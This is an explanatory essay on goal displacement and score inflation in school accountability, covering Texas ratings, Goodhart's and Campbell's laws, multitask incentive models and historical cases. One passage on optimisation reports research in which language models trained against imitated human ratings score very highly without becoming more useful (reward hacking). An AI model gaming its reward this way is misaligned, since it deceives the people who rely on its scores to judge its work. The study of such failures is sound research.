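# AI and goal displacement in school accountability: teaching to the test, score inflation and the checks that keep measurement honest

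## How schools are held to account and how a measure can replace its purpose

School accountability means judging schools by measured results, mostly test scores but also graduation rates and similar figures, and attaching consequences to those judgments. An accountability system is the set of rules that turns the figures into public ratings and consequences for schools, districts or teachers.

For some decades after the Second World War, the stakes in American testing were low, and publishers sold standardised tests largely as a way to find a pupil's strengths and weaknesses. In *Adapting Educational Measurement to the Demands of Test-Based Accountability*, the Harvard testing specialist Daniel Koretz (2015) traces the rise in stakes to the 1970s, when states began to set minimum-competency tests, and describes how the pressure grew from there. In the 1990s, Kentucky and other states rewarded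 or penalised schools for changes in their scores. Federal law adopted a version of that scheme in 2002, and many states later began to judge individual teachers by their pupils' results.

Parents and taxpayers want children to learn to read, calculate and reason. Officials cannot observe that directly across a whole state, so accountability systems rely on scores. A school under pressure can raise its scores by teaching better, but also in ways that leave the children hardly better educated. Sociologists use the term goal displacement for this shift from pursuing the purpose to pursuing the indicator. Artificial intelligence now affects the process at several points, and whether it worsens goal displacement or helps to limit it is an open question.

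### One system from end to end: Texas

Texas grades its public schools from A to F every summer, based mainly on the State of Texas Assessments of Academic Readiness (STAAR). Several steps connect a child's lesson to the school's grade, and the fourth-grade mathematics test, taken by children aged nine or ten, illustrates the first.

School accountability begins with a curriculum. The Texas Education Agency's *STAAR Grade 4 Math Blueprint* lists 41 standards, and teachers must teach all of them. The test has 32 questions worth 40 points, so if each question covers one standard, at least nine standards go untested in any given year. The blueprint also sets in advance a range for the number of questions on each part of the subject, such as eight to ten on geometry and measurement and three to five on data analysis and personal finance.

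Cut scores are the minimum scores pupils need to count in each category. According to the Texas Education Agency's *Raw Score Conversion Table Grade 4 Mathematics* (2026), a pupil in spring 2026 needed 18 of the 40 points for "Approaches Grade Level", 24 for "Meets" and 31 for "Masters". The school's figures are then based on how many pupils reach each cut score, rather than on their points. A pupil who moves from 17 points to 18 therefore improves the school's figures, but one who moves from 18 to 23 does not, despite having learned much more.

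Texas then averages the percentages of results at or above the three cut scores. In an example from the Texas Education Agency's *Accountability Rating System Manual* (2026), a school has 1,617 test results across all subjects. Of these, 54 percent reach Approaches or better, 33 percent reach Meets or better and 21 percent reach Masters, for an average of 36. The state rescales this raw score to look like a familiar school mark. High schools with a raw score from 35 to 40 fall in the D band, which runs from 60 to 69, and a formula sets the score within the band: 69 − 9 × (40 − 36) / (40 − 35) = 61.8, which rounds to 62.

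For a high school, the same manual combines that number with two others to give a mark for "Student Achievement":

| Component | Weight | Raw figure | Scaled score | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STAAR results | 40% | 36 | 62 | 24.8 |
| College, career and military readiness | 40% | 84 | 86 | 34.4 |
| Share of pupils graduating | 20% | 90.4 | 60 | 12.0 |
| Whole mark | 100% | | 71 (a C) | 71.2 |

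The readiness figure is the share of graduates who meet any one item on a long list, including a high enough score on an Advanced Placement exam, an approved industry certificate and enlistment in the armed forces. The state has had to cap the share of a school's graduates who can count through certificates that no longer meet its criteria at a fifth, or five graduates if that is more.

Yet the school in the example ends up with a B. Texas also scores "School Progress", which is the higher of two figures, one for pupils' growth since the previous year and one for achievement compared with schools that have a similar share of poor pupils. Here the higher figure is 89. Under the Texas Education Agency manual, the higher of the achievement and progress scores counts for 70 percent of the overall grade, and "Closing the Gaps", which looks at results by race, income and other groupings, counts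 for 30 percent. The school scores 81 on that last part, so its total is 62.3 + 24.3 = 86.6, rounded to 87. Its achievement score of 71 does not count towards the total, though other rules cap the grade of a school that does badly in several areas at once. There is a good argument for using the higher score, because a school whose pupils arrive far behind deserves credit for helping them progress. But a parent who sees the B would not guess that only a third of the test results met the grade-level standard.

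According to the Texas Education Agency's *Highlights of the 2026 A–F Accountability System Ratings* (2026), 8,545 schools received a letter grade. A quarter got an A, and 357 (4.2 percent) got an F. The share of pupils reaching the Meets level rose by two percentage points to 52 percent, and the share reaching Masters rose by three to 24 percent. Those rises may reflect better teaching, better preparation for this particular test, or both, and the ratings alone are not enough to tell which.

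Under a 2015 Texas law, if a school gets five Fs in a row, the education commissioner must either close it or replace the district's elected board with appointed managers, who often bring in a new superintendent (Dey, *Texas public school takeovers*, 2026). Seven districts, including Houston and Fort Worth, have lost their elected boards since 2023. One failing school can trigger a takeover even if the district's average is good. Austin's district earned a B overall in 2026, but two of its middle schools, Burnet and Webb, had reached their fifth F (Courier Texas, *Texas graded its public schools*, 2026). By October, Austin Current was reporting on what a state takeover would cost local taxpayers (*Austin taxpayers will pickup bill for state school intervention*, 2026).

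The rules also change. Gina Hinojosa, who as a legislator called the ratings "rigged", won the governorship in November 2026. Menchaca (2026), in *Managers in Texas takeover school districts brace for removal*, reported that Hinojosa was choosing a new commissioner, who could replace any of the appointed managers. A state law, House Bill 8, schedules the replacement of STAAR with another test for 2027–28, according to Texas Policy Research's *Texas A-F School Ratings Stay Flat as District Ratings Improve* (2026). The Texas Education Agency (2026) has promised not to raise the rating thresholds in its 2028 system for five years. Fixed thresholds make ratings comparable from one year to the next, but they also give schools a target they can study.

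### Federal law and England's tables

Texas sets its own rules for grading schools, within federal limits. The No Child Left Behind Act, in force from 2002, required states to test reading and mathematics every year in grades 3 to 8 and once in high school, with the goal that all pupils would be proficient by 2014. Schools that missed their yearly targets faced increasingly severe sanctions set by federal law. The Every Student Succeeds Act, which replaced No Child Left Behind in 2015, kept the annual tests but relaxed many of the accountability requirements (Education Week, 2025). States now choose most of the goals and remedies. In England, the Department for Education publishes performance tables for individual schools. The main measure for secondary schools has for some years been Progress 8, which compares pupils' results in eight subjects at 16 with those of pupils across the country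 who had similar scores at 11. The department could not calculate it for 2025 or 2026 because the pandemic had cancelled the tests those pupils would have taken at 11. A poor score does not trigger an automatic takeover, as it can in Texas. Inspectors from Ofsted, the schools inspectorate, visit schools and judge them partly on their results.

As of late 2026, American states must still distinguish among all their public schools every year and identify the ones that need support. Under the Texas Education Agency's *Academic Accountability System Framework for 2026 Ratings* (2026), Texas identifies the lowest-scoring 5 percent of the schools that receive federal money for poor pupils, and any high school that graduates fewer than two-thirds of its pupils within six years. A letter from the U.S. Department of Education (2026) to Texas restates that states must calculate achievement over at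 least 95 percent of pupils. Under this rule, a school gains little by keeping weak pupils away on test day.

However, the federal government has begun to grant exceptions. Iowa and Louisiana won waivers in the first half of 2026 that concern how they spend federal money. *Trump Admin. Issues Broadest Waiver Yet on School Accountability, Funding* (Stone and Sawchuk, 2026) reports that Indiana's waiver, granted in June, was the first to change how a state rates schools. It covers only high schools. Graduation rates and standardised tests will each count for 10 percent of a school's grade, and the other 80 percent will come from measures that may include advanced courses, workforce credentials and end-of-course tests. The Education Trust (EdTrust), an advocacy group, objected that schools would have less reason to get every pupil to graduate. Later in the year, in *ESSA Waivers Done the Right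 Way*, EdTrust criticised a series of further approvals over the summer but supported a request from the District of Columbia's education office, OSSE, for a one-year pause in both rating schools and identifying weak ones.

Indiana's change is directly relevant to goal displacement because it moves pressure from a few test scores to measures such as completed courses, which schools play a large part in awarding.

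### Goal displacement, Campbell's law and Goodhart's law

Goal displacement happens when an organisation comes to pursue a means or an indicator instead of the purpose it was set up to serve. The American sociologist Robert Merton described it in his 1940 essay *Bureaucratic Structure and Personality*. In his account, an organisation adopts rules because they serve its purpose, and it trains its staff to follow them strictly. Over time the staff come to value the rules for themselves, even where following them defeats the purpose, and "an instrumental value becomes a terminal value". This can happen without any numerical measure, as when a school still insists on silent corridors long after everyone has forgotten the reason for the rule.

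Campbell's law, set out by the psychologist Donald Campbell in 1976, holds that the more people use a quantitative indicator for social decisions, the more it will face "corruption pressures" and the more it will distort the processes it is supposed to monitor. The education historian Diane Ravitch quotes the passage and applies it to cheating and to the narrowing of the curriculum. In his 1976 paper, Campbell also granted that achievement tests may well be "valuable indicators of general school achievement" so long as teaching is "aimed at general competence". But he thought that when scores become the goal of teaching, the tests lose their value as indicators and distort the teaching.

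Goodhart's law comes from monetary policy. In 1975 Charles Goodhart, an economist who advised the Bank of England, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once a government tries to use it for control. Central bankers had noticed that the money supply moved with the wider economy, but the link weakened when they tried to use it to guide policy. Most people know the law in the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's later wording: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

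Goal displacement, Goodhart's law and Campbell's law describe different things, though people often use them as synonyms. Merton was describing what an organisation is trying to do, while Goodhart was describing whether a correlation survives being used. Campbell claimed both that the indicator becomes less reliable and that the activity behind it suffers. One of these problems can occur without the others. If a teacher who cares only about children's understanding is ordered to drill old test questions, the link between scores and understanding weakens even though the teacher's goal hasn't changed. A school that cares only about its rating may find that teaching reading well is the surest way to raise it, in which case the measure remains sound despite the shift in the school's goal. Much of the argument over accountability is about how common that second kind of school is.

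The worry that tests will displace the goals of teaching is older than any of the current accountability laws. Koretz quotes E. F. Lindquist, a founder of standardised achievement testing, who warned in 1951 that the behaviour measured by a widely used test tends to become "the real objective of instruction". At the time, test scores had almost no consequences.

### Forty words that stand for ten thousand

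A good test can turn into a bad one merely because people care about the result. This can happen because any test of reasonable length samples only a small part of its domain, which is the whole body of knowledge and skill that its score is meant to support conclusions about.

Suppose the domain is a vocabulary of 10,000 words, and a pupil knows half of them. Nobody can ask about all 10,000, so an examiner draws 40 at random. The pupil will get about 20 right, give or take three or so by luck. The examiner, who cares about the 40 words only as a sample of the rest, can fairly conclude that the pupil knows about half the domain.

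Now suppose the teacher gets the list and spends a week on it. The pupil scores 40 out of 40, which suggests mastery of the whole vocabulary, but has learned only 20 new words and knows 5,020. The score has risen by 50 percentage points and the pupil's command of the domain by 0.2 percentage points. When test scores rise more than pupils' command of the domain, the difference is called score inflation.

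This can happen without a stolen list. Suppose the words change every year, but old papers show that 30 of the 40 always come from the same 500. A sensible teacher under pressure teaches those 500. The pupil, who already knew half of them, learns 250 useful words, gets all 30 of the predictable questions and about half of the other ten right, and scores 35. The pupil's score is 87.5 percent, but they know only 52.5 percent of the domain. The teacher broke no rule and the pupil did learn something, but most of the gain is inflation. If old papers also showed that the longest of the four answers was usually right, the class could practise picking it and gain marks without learning a word. This is called coaching, which means preparation that exploits a test's format, wording or marking rules and does not carry over to other tests of the same domain.

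In this example, a tester could check for inflation by giving the same pupil 40 new words, chosen another way. The score would fall back to about 21. Researchers have done the equivalent with real tests, and Koretz concludes that inflation is common and often very large. But a score that rises under pressure is not necessarily inflated. If the teacher responds by spending more time on vocabulary, working harder or finding a better way to teach it, the pupil will do better on the new words too. Koretz counts all three responses as producing real gains.

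### The case for measuring from outside

If schools stopped testing, or stopped publishing the results, people would have to rely on other indicators, some of which are worse. FutureEd's *Why Weakening School Accountability Undermines Student Learning* points to the University of California, San Diego, which reported a sharp rise in entrants unable to do anything close to college mathematics. Those students had earned As and Bs in school courses that sounded demanding, and the university system had stopped considering admission test scores. School grades had drifted upward with no outside measure to check them. The commentary also partly blames weaker accountability for a decade of stagnation in schools, which is much harder to show. The San Diego case supports the need for a measure that the school does not control, but it provides less evidence on whether anyone should lose a job over the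 result.

Good averages can also conceal weak schools. Austin's B as a district gave families no sign of five straight Fs at Burnet and Webb, which became visible only when each school received its own grade. Averages can also conceal weak results among groups of pupils within a school, which is why federal law requires results to be broken down by race, income and disability. Brookings' *The costs of misusing test-based accountability in schools*, a review of Koretz's book *The Testing Charade*, accepts most of the book's charges against the present system. But the reviewer worried that, without tests, teachers might leave out material and the public might lose sight of disadvantaged pupils. Koretz does not propose abolishing testing either. The book recommends treating scores as a reason to look more closely at a school, with inspectors trained to spot inappropriate test preparation.

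So the live dispute is over how much should hang on the number, and what else should stand beside it.

### Where AI comes in

AI enters this chain in four roles, and each of them bears on a different link.

AI tutoring and practice programs teach pupils by explaining material, setting exercises and correcting them. What the children learn depends a good deal on whether the designers built the program around the subject or around the test.

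Pupils can also use a chatbot to write an essay or solve a problem set that a teacher then grades, and course grades feed into credits, graduation rates and readiness figures. Tests taken under supervision and without outside help are much less exposed to this. The FutureEd commentary, by a college instructor, reports that judging students' writing and reasoning has become much harder within a couple of years, and recommends supervised standardised tests partly for that reason. On this view, AI strengthens the case for the kind of test that Campbell warned about.

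Schools also use AI to predict from past scores and attendance which pupils are likely to reach a cut score. A school can use the forecast to find the pupils who are furthest behind, or those at 17 points who need one more to reach the cut score.

Finally, AI marks written answers. Texas does this on its STAAR tests with a scoring engine, which is software trained on answers marked by humans. Cheap marking could let a state set more writing and fewer multiple-choice questions, and so test more of the domain. It could also lead schools to coach students in whatever features the engine tends to give high marks.

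## Why pressure on an incomplete measure distorts it, and when AI makes that worse

A school that wants a higher score can teach the subject or coach for the test, and how it divides its time depends on how much an hour of each will raise the score. Economists study such choices with principal-agent theory, which is about how one party (the principal) can get another (the agent) to do what it wants when it cannot observe all of the agent's work. In school accountability, the principal is the state and the agent is the school or the teacher.

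### Rewarding one task out of two

The standard model comes from Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*. The agent in their model has several jobs, so pay for one also affects the others. Most earlier models dealt with how strongly to pay for results when the agent has only one job. The paper's opening example is the American controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to give up "promoting curiosity and creative thinking" in favour of the basic skills that standardised tests cover.

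Suppose a teacher works on basic skills, which a test measures with some error, and on higher-order thinking, which nobody can measure. An extra hour on basic skills is worth b₁ to the public, and an extra hour on thinking is worth b₂. If the state pays more for basic-skills results, the teacher spends more time on them, and each extra hour takes s hours away from thinking. For a teacher who does not mind risk, the reward that serves the public best is

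b₁ − s × b₂

If the two tasks do not compete, s is zero and the state should pay the full value, b₁. Suppose instead that an hour on either task is worth 1 and each extra hour on basic skills takes half an hour from thinking, so s is 0.5. The best reward is then 0.5. If each extra hour takes a full hour from thinking, the best reward is zero. If s is 0.5 but an hour of thinking is worth 3, the best reward is −0.5, which means the state should penalise high scores.

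Holmstrom and Milgrom divide this expression by a term that grows with the noise in the test and with the teacher's dislike of risk, so the best reward is closer to zero when the test is noisier. They also allow for tasks that help each other. If work on basic skills makes it easier for the teacher to teach thinking, s is negative and the best reward is higher than b₁. These results assume that teachers would teach some thinking without extra pay.

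The paper also proves that a flat wage can be the best contract even when a good measure exists. The proof concerns a home-repair contractor. Finishing on time is easy to check, but nobody can measure courtesy or attention to detail. Suppose the job is worth nothing without those two qualities, and the contractor is happy to work a certain number of hours without a bonus. Any bonus for punctuality then draws all the contractor's attention to finishing on time, which makes the job worthless. On a flat wage, the contractor has no reason to favour one part of the work and will follow the customer's wishes.

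Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that opponents of test-based pay had argued for the same contract. But the proof assumes that hours are perfectly interchangeable between tasks and that the unmeasured task is indispensable, and a real school meets these conditions only roughly. A weaker conclusion applies better to schools: the harder it is to measure the rest of a job, the less an employer should pay for the part that is easy to measure.

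One remedy in the paper is to split the job, so that some teachers cover basic skills, with pay tied to results, while others teach thinking on a flat wage. AI practice software might offer a version of that split if teachers used the hours it freed for discussion and writing. In his Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, Holmström (2016) described a broader shift in economists' models of incentives, from a narrow focus on pay for performance to several tasks and many non-financial instruments.

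*Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement* (Baker, 1992) studies contracts that reward something other than what the employer wants. Such contracts generally fail to produce the best possible effort, even from a worker who does not mind risk. How well they work depends on how closely the actions that raise the measure match the actions that raise the true value. This is a stricter requirement than correlation between the measure and the value. The schools with the highest scores may well be the ones where children learn most, but the easiest way for any of them to gain five more points may not involve any additional learning.

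### A hundred hours to divide

In an invented example, a school has 100 hours before a test and splits them between teaching (T hours) and coaching (C hours). Its pupils' learning, in points, is 6√T, and their score is 6√T + 4k√C, where k is the productivity of coaching and starts at 1. Because of the square roots, each further hour of an activity adds less than the one before. The first 25 hours of teaching add 30 points, and the next 25 add about 12.

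A school that aims only for learning teaches for all 100 hours, and its pupils gain 60 points of learning and score 60. A school that aims only for a high score shifts hours into coaching until an extra hour of either activity would add the same amount to the score. An extra hour of teaching adds about 3/√T points, and an extra hour of coaching adds about 2k/√C. Setting these equal gives C/T = 4k²/9. With k at 1, the school teaches for 69 hours and coaches for 31. The score rises to 72.1, while learning falls to 49.9.

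Now let AI make the school's hours more productive:

| Effect of AI | Teaching hours | Coaching hours | Learning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 69 | 31 | 49.9 | 72.1 |
| Doubles the return to coaching | 36 | 64 | 36.0 | 100.0 |
| Doubles the return to teaching | 90 | 10 | 113.8 | 126.5 |
| Doubles both | 69 | 31 | 99.8 | 144.2 |

The score goes up in every case, so an official who saw only the scores could not tell a technology that doubled learning from one that cut it by more than a quarter.

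How the school splits its time between coaching and teaching depends on their relative productivity. If AI made both ten times as productive, the school would still coach for 31 hours. Pupils' learning depends on the quality of teaching as well as the time spent on it, so a shift towards coaching doesn't necessarily leave them worse off. If AI doubles the return to coaching, it has to raise the return to teaching by about 23 percent to keep learning at 49.9, even though the school then spends more than half its time on coaching.

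A less predictable test can undo the harm. Suppose AI has doubled the return to coaching, and the test's designers then halve it by varying the content and format. The school goes back to 69 hours of teaching, and learning recovers from 36 to 49.9. But the published score drops from 100 to 72, which the public could easily mistake for a collapse in standards.

This is all arithmetic, and nobody has measured k in a real school. AI could favour either activity. A language model makes coaching easier because it can turn a few old papers into any number of similar questions and point out which topics keep coming up. But coaching was already fairly easy, since schools have long had old papers and practice booklets, whereas individual explanation used to require a tutor for each child. AI may therefore add more to individual explanation than to coaching. The designers' aims matter too, and in one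 tutoring experiment a metric rose while the quality of the tutoring fell.

Economists and computer scientists have built similar models of other settings. *Performance Manipulation* (2026) describes people who compete on measured performance and divide their effort between creative work, which benefits able people more, and mechanical work, which AI makes easier for everybody. In the model, once AI is good enough, mechanical work crowds out creative work at every level of ability, and measured performance no longer distinguishes able people from the rest. The paper tests the model on nearly 1,500 code scripts from Kaggle, a site that hosts data-science competitions, not on data from schools.

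*Preventing the Collapse of Peer Review Requires Verification-First AI* (You, Cao and Gurevych, 2026) applies the idea to scientists, who can put effort into sound work or into polish that impresses reviewers. Reviewers properly check a share q of papers, and polish helps only in the rest, so the expected benefit of polish is (1 − q)γ, where γ is how well polish works on an unchecked paper. If AI doubles γ, reviewers can cancel the effect by halving the unchecked share, for example by checking 60 percent of papers instead of 20 percent.

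The square roots in the 100-hour example ensure that the school always does some teaching. But in the model by You and colleagues, researchers may stop doing sound work altogether if the return to polish is at least as high as the return to the first bit of sound work, even in a field that still has an excellent reputation. For a school, the counterpart of q is the chance that somebody independent checks what the pupils know.

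### What the example leaves out

Real schools differ from the one in the example, mostly in ways that reduce the harm. Many teachers would be ashamed to spend a third of the year on test tricks. Suppose instead that the school cares equally about its pupils' learning and their score. It then teaches for 90 hours instead of 69, and learning is 56.9. If AI doubles the return to coaching, this school cuts teaching to 69 hours, the same as the purely score-driven school before AI. Professional ethics therefore reduce the distortion, but schools still teach less when coaching becomes more effective.

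The example also assumes that staff know exactly what an hour of coaching will achieve. Real staff often guess, and some of their test preparation raises neither learning nor scores. If this uncertainty makes coaching look unpromising, they are less likely to take time from teaching for it. AI could change that by showing a school which question types offer the easiest marks, though it could equally show which children have misunderstood fractions.

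The example also leaves out the fear of getting caught. Some ways of raising a score clearly break the rules, and a head teacher who might lose their career over them will weigh that risk against the gain. Ordinary coaching carries little such risk because it is usually legal.

Finally, the example fixes the total at 100 hours, but supporters of accountability expect pressure to make people work harder. If it does, learning can rise despite the coaching. The score-driven school would need a total of about 144 hours to get back to 100 hours of teaching and 60 points of learning. We would need evidence from real schools to know whether they respond that strongly.

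### Pushing harder on a flawed measure

The 100-hour example concerns how one school spends its time, but people also use flawed measures to choose among many options. A separate body of mathematics describes what happens as they choose more strictly. A state makes this kind of choice when it singles out the schools with the largest gains for praise or money, as does a software company when it keeps whichever version of its tutoring program produces the highest scores.

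El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, model a measure as the true goal plus an error, and ask what happens to the goal as selection narrows to the options that score highest on the measure. The answer depends mainly on the tails of the distributions, meaning how common extreme values are. Adult height has light tails, since nobody is three times as tall as the average, while wealth has heavy tails, since a few people own many thousands of times the average. If errors have light tails, an option with an outstanding score is usually very good and also somewhat lucky. If errors have heavy tails and true quality does not, an outstanding score usually comes from one enormous error.

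Suppose 1,000 schools have true gains spread evenly from 0 to 10 points. The measured gain is correct in 990 of them, but in ten schools, chosen at random, a mistake or manipulation adds 30 points. The average true gain across all schools is 5. It rises to about 7.5 among the 500 schools with the highest measured gains and to 9.1 among the top 100, so up to this point, selecting more strictly helps. But among the top 20 the average falls back to 7.5, and the top ten are exactly the ten schools with errors, whose average true gain is 5, no better than if the state had picked ten schools at random.

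El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove results of this shape for particular distributions. When the true goal has an upper limit and the error follows a power law, a common kind of heavy tail, stricter selection first raises the expected goal, then lowers it back towards the average it would have without selection. Their rough guide for such errors is that selecting more narrowly than about the top half can be counterproductive even if the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, which most testing specialists would consider very good. Selecting the top 1 percent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995.

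With light tails the news is much better. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, examine the case in which both the goal and the error follow the normal, bell-shaped distribution and the goal varies more than the error. Let a be the variance of the goal, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which describes how far they move together. Among options that score above a very high threshold m, the expected goal is roughly

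m × (a + c) / (a + b + 2c)

If the goal's variance is four times the error's and the two are unrelated, this comes to 0.8m, so about four-fifths of an extremely high score reflects the goal. The measure gets steadily worse at ranking the options that remain, but stricter selection still improves the goal. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this the "benign" form of Goodhart's law.

Selecting the options that score highest on a measure can give a worse result on the actual goal than choosing at random, if the measure's error is related to the goal. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a case in which the worst options have the most extreme errors, so the expected value of the goal falls without limit as selection becomes stricter. A milder version could happen in schools if the leaders of the weakest schools are the most desperate and so the most likely to manipulate results.

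Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) tested part of this theory on AI systems in *Catastrophic Goodhart*. They studied a common way of training language models, in which a second program imitates human ratings and the model learns to score highly on them. They proved that light-tailed errors in the ratings, where extreme errors are very rare, do little harm, while heavy-tailed errors, where extreme errors are more common, allow a model to score extremely high without being any more useful. Their measurements of actual rating programs were consistent with light tails, but they warned that future sources of ratings might be different, because heavy tails are common elsewhere.

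The method and strength of optimisation also matter. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that picking the best of a limited number of answers avoids the severe failure even when the tails are moderately heavy. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), high marks go with real quality early in training but with superficial features later. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) proves what it calls "Goldilocks' Law", that a system of limited ability can do better by pursuing a rough measure than by ignoring it, but a sufficiently capable system pursuing the same measure causes a catastrophe.

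The point about optimisation strength also applies to school tests, though "catastrophe" is the wrong word for their results. A few busy teachers with a box of past exam papers are weak optimisers, and a rough measure may guide them well enough. Software that can try thousands of practice routines and keep the ones that add the most points optimises the same measure much more strongly.

### Whether school scores have heavy tails

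The practical danger requires only that a few errors be large compared with the real differences between schools, as in the 1,000-school example. School scores cannot have heavy tails in the strict mathematical sense, because they are capped. A fourth-grader in Texas can get at most 40 points on the mathematics test, and a school can have at most 100 percent of its pupils above a cut score.

This seems unlikely for ordinary coaching, because most schools under pressure do some of it and the effects probably differ moderately between schools. It is more plausible for year-to-year gains, where a very small school can jump by luck and a school whose staff tamper with answers can jump much further. The evidence of score inflation that Koretz reviewed shows that errors are often large, but a large average error is little guide to how common or how large extreme errors are.

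The danger is therefore greatest at the top of a list of gains, and a state that awards prizes there should check the winners first. The danger is smaller at the bottom. In the 1,000-school example, the 50 schools with the lowest measured gains have an average true gain of only about 0.25, because a huge upward error can only take a school off that list. The list misses about one weak school in a hundred. It would miss many more if weak schools were the most likely to manipulate their results, but a flawed measure is generally safer for finding schools that need help than for finding schools that deserve a bonus.

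Learning can also fall without any heavy tail. In the 100-hour example, coaching can never add more than 40 points to the score when k is 1, but learning still falls because coaching uses up teaching time. This seems to describe daily life in schools much better than a rare and gigantic error does, so the multitask model is probably the better guide to how AI will affect most schools.

Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can know in advance when a measure will break down under pressure, because people cannot specify their true goal precisely enough to know how the errors behave. They are writing about general-purpose AI, and they conclude that developers should limit how hard they optimise it. Their argument applies only partly to schools, because a state can give an audit test, a second test of the same domain with few consequences attached, to see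 how far official scores have drifted from what pupils can do. No comparable test exists for curiosity and persistence, so the argument still applies to them.

### Schools that buy too much AI

Schools choose how much AI to buy, and *Training for Obsolescence?* (Peterson, 2025) models that choice. In the model, a school can use AI to teach a skill that is easy to measure, such as routine coding. More AI raises this skill, with diminishing returns, but also weakens qualities such as persistence, which pupils build by struggling with hard problems. The school compares the cost of AI only with the gain in the measured skill. A well-informed planner would also subtract the lost persistence, and so buy less.

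Suppose the benefit of each added unit of AI use starts at 10 and falls steadily to zero at full use. Each unit costs 4 and does 3 of harm to persistence. The school expands its use until the added benefit falls to the cost of 4, at 60 percent of full use. The planner also counts the harm, so it stops when the added benefit falls to 7, at 30 percent. If the cost drops to 2, the school goes to 80 percent and the planner to 50 percent. Both use more AI, but the gap stays at 30 percentage points. Peterson shows that cheaper AI widens the gap only under a further condition, which in this example would mean that each extra unit of AI does more harm than the one before.

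Peterson's school also makes the mistake of judging skills by the wages they used to bring, although AI is driving down wages for the same routine skills it helps to teach. As AI spreads, the school devotes more time to those skills, while the informed planner would devote less.

The evidence behind the model is thin, and Peterson presents it as suggestive. Twenty educators each rated how much AI would improve the teaching of eight skills. Across the 90 skills covered, those with higher ratings also tended to rank higher on an index, built by Peterson with language models, of how easily AI could replace each skill at work (rank correlation 0.377). The educators also expected AI to be less effective at teaching qualities such as perseverance and ethical reasoning. The survey recorded only expectations and did not measure whether any pupil became less persistent.

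The conclusion about overbuying depends heavily on the model's assumption that the program harms persistence. A tutoring program might instead build persistence, for example by setting problems that a child can only just manage. The school would then be ignoring a benefit. If the 3 points of harm in the example became 3 points of benefit, the best level of use would be 90 percent, and the school that stopped at 60 percent would be buying too little.

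## Teaching narrowed to what the test samples

An honest teacher can raise test scores without a matching rise in learning. In the 100-hour example, coaching meant everything a school did purely for the score, but real test preparation mixes activities with different effects. Koretz distinguishes coaching from reallocation, which means shifting time and other resources towards what the test covers.

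Schools can move time from one subject to another. Suppose a primary school cuts two hours of history a week and spends them on reading, which the state tests. The children probably read better, and a different reading test would show the same gain, so their reading scores are not inflated. But they know less history, and no test score shows that loss.

Reallocating teaching time within a subject can inflate scores. Suppose algebra and geometry each make up half of what the public means by mathematics, but algebra carries 80 percent of the marks on the test. A class that knows half of each scores 50. Its teacher then moves time from geometry to algebra, until the class knows 70 percent of the algebra and 30 percent of the geometry. The score rises to 62, although the class still knows only half of the mathematics. The algebra and geometry marks are both accurate, but the test inflates the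 total by weighting them wrongly. Such a shift can also be an improvement if the teacher had been spending weeks on something unimportant.

Koretz's example of coaching is a preparation book for the Massachusetts tests that advised pupils to memorise common Pythagorean triples, such as 3:4:5, which are whole-number side lengths of right-angled triangles. A pupil who sees sides of 3 and 4 can write down 5 without understanding Pythagoras's theorem, but can't find the third side when the first two are 4 and 6, so even the mark for that one topic is too high. A little coaching can be fair if a test's format is so strange that pupils who know the material would otherwise get questions wrong.

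Test designers can counter reallocation within a subject by varying the topics from year to year, but to counter coaching they also have to vary how the questions present each topic.

### Payment by Results in Victorian England

England and Wales paid elementary schools partly by examination results from 1862 to 1897. *Payment by Results* (Rapple, 1994) reconstructs the system from the annual reports of the inspectors who examined the children. A school could claim eight shillings for each child over six who had attended often enough, but it lost a third of that for each failure in reading, writing or arithmetic. It also received four shillings for each pupil in average attendance. A school with 100 eligible children could earn about £20 for attendance and up to £40 from the examination. School managers often paid teachers a small fixed salary plus some or all of the grant.

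Geography, grammar and history earned schools no grants at first. Many schools dropped them, and others set them aside for two or three months before the inspector came. When the government offered extra grants for such subjects in 1867, many teachers who had said there was no time for them began to teach one of them.

Schools narrowed their teaching even further in reading. For years the inspector had to examine children from a book the school already used, so teachers commonly chose a short, easy one and drilled it for twelve months until most of the class knew it by heart. In 1869 one inspector described telling fluent readers to shut the book and carry on, which they proudly did. Other inspectors asked children to read backwards. These improvised audit tests showed whether a child could read or only recite. Matthew Arnold, the poet and inspector, reported that schools could get children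 through the examination "without their really knowing how to read, write, or cipher".

Some inspectors saw benefits, as teachers paid more attention to the youngest children and to slower ones, whom they had often ignored before. Rapple thinks that accuracy in basic arithmetic probably improved too. Nobody gave comparable tests before and after 1862, so the size of the gains and losses is unknown. Arnold had opposed the scheme from the start, but complaints about memorised reading books recur in the inspectors' reports for more than a decade, so they probably did not come only from opponents.

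The government dismantled the system in stages. From 1890 inspectors had to examine only a third of the pupils individually in the basic subjects, and from 1895 they could replace the annual examination at good schools with unannounced visits.

### Every state above average

In 1987 John Cannell, a physician in West Virginia, wondered why the state's pupils kept scoring above the national average when West Virginia did poorly on other measures. He surveyed the other states and found that every one reported above-average scores in its elementary schools. The finding became known as the Lake Wobegon effect, after a fictional town where all the children are above average. As Phelps (2010) explains in *The Source of Lake Wobegon*, school districts bought these tests from commercial publishers and gave them to their own pupils. The districts could reuse the same questions every year and mark the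 tests themselves.

The "national average" came from a sample of pupils whom the publisher had tested some years earlier, so every state could beat it if scores had risen since. To find out whether such a rise was real, Koretz, Linn and colleagues (1991), in *The Effects of High-Stakes Testing On Achievement*, examined a large, poor, unnamed urban district. The district used one commercial multiple-choice test until 1986, then switched to another. In 1990 the researchers gave the old test again to 840 third-graders in 36 schools.

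The scores below are grade equivalents, which give the grade and month of the school year in which a result would be typical. An average third-grader tested in spring would score 3.7.

| Mathematics test | Score of the median school |
|---|---|
| Old test, 1986, its last official year | 4.25 |
| New test, 1987, its first year | 3.7 |
| New test, 1990 | 4.3 |
| Old test, 1990, given by the researchers | 3.83 |
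| The same 1990 results on the old test, compared with a more recent national sample | 3.7 |

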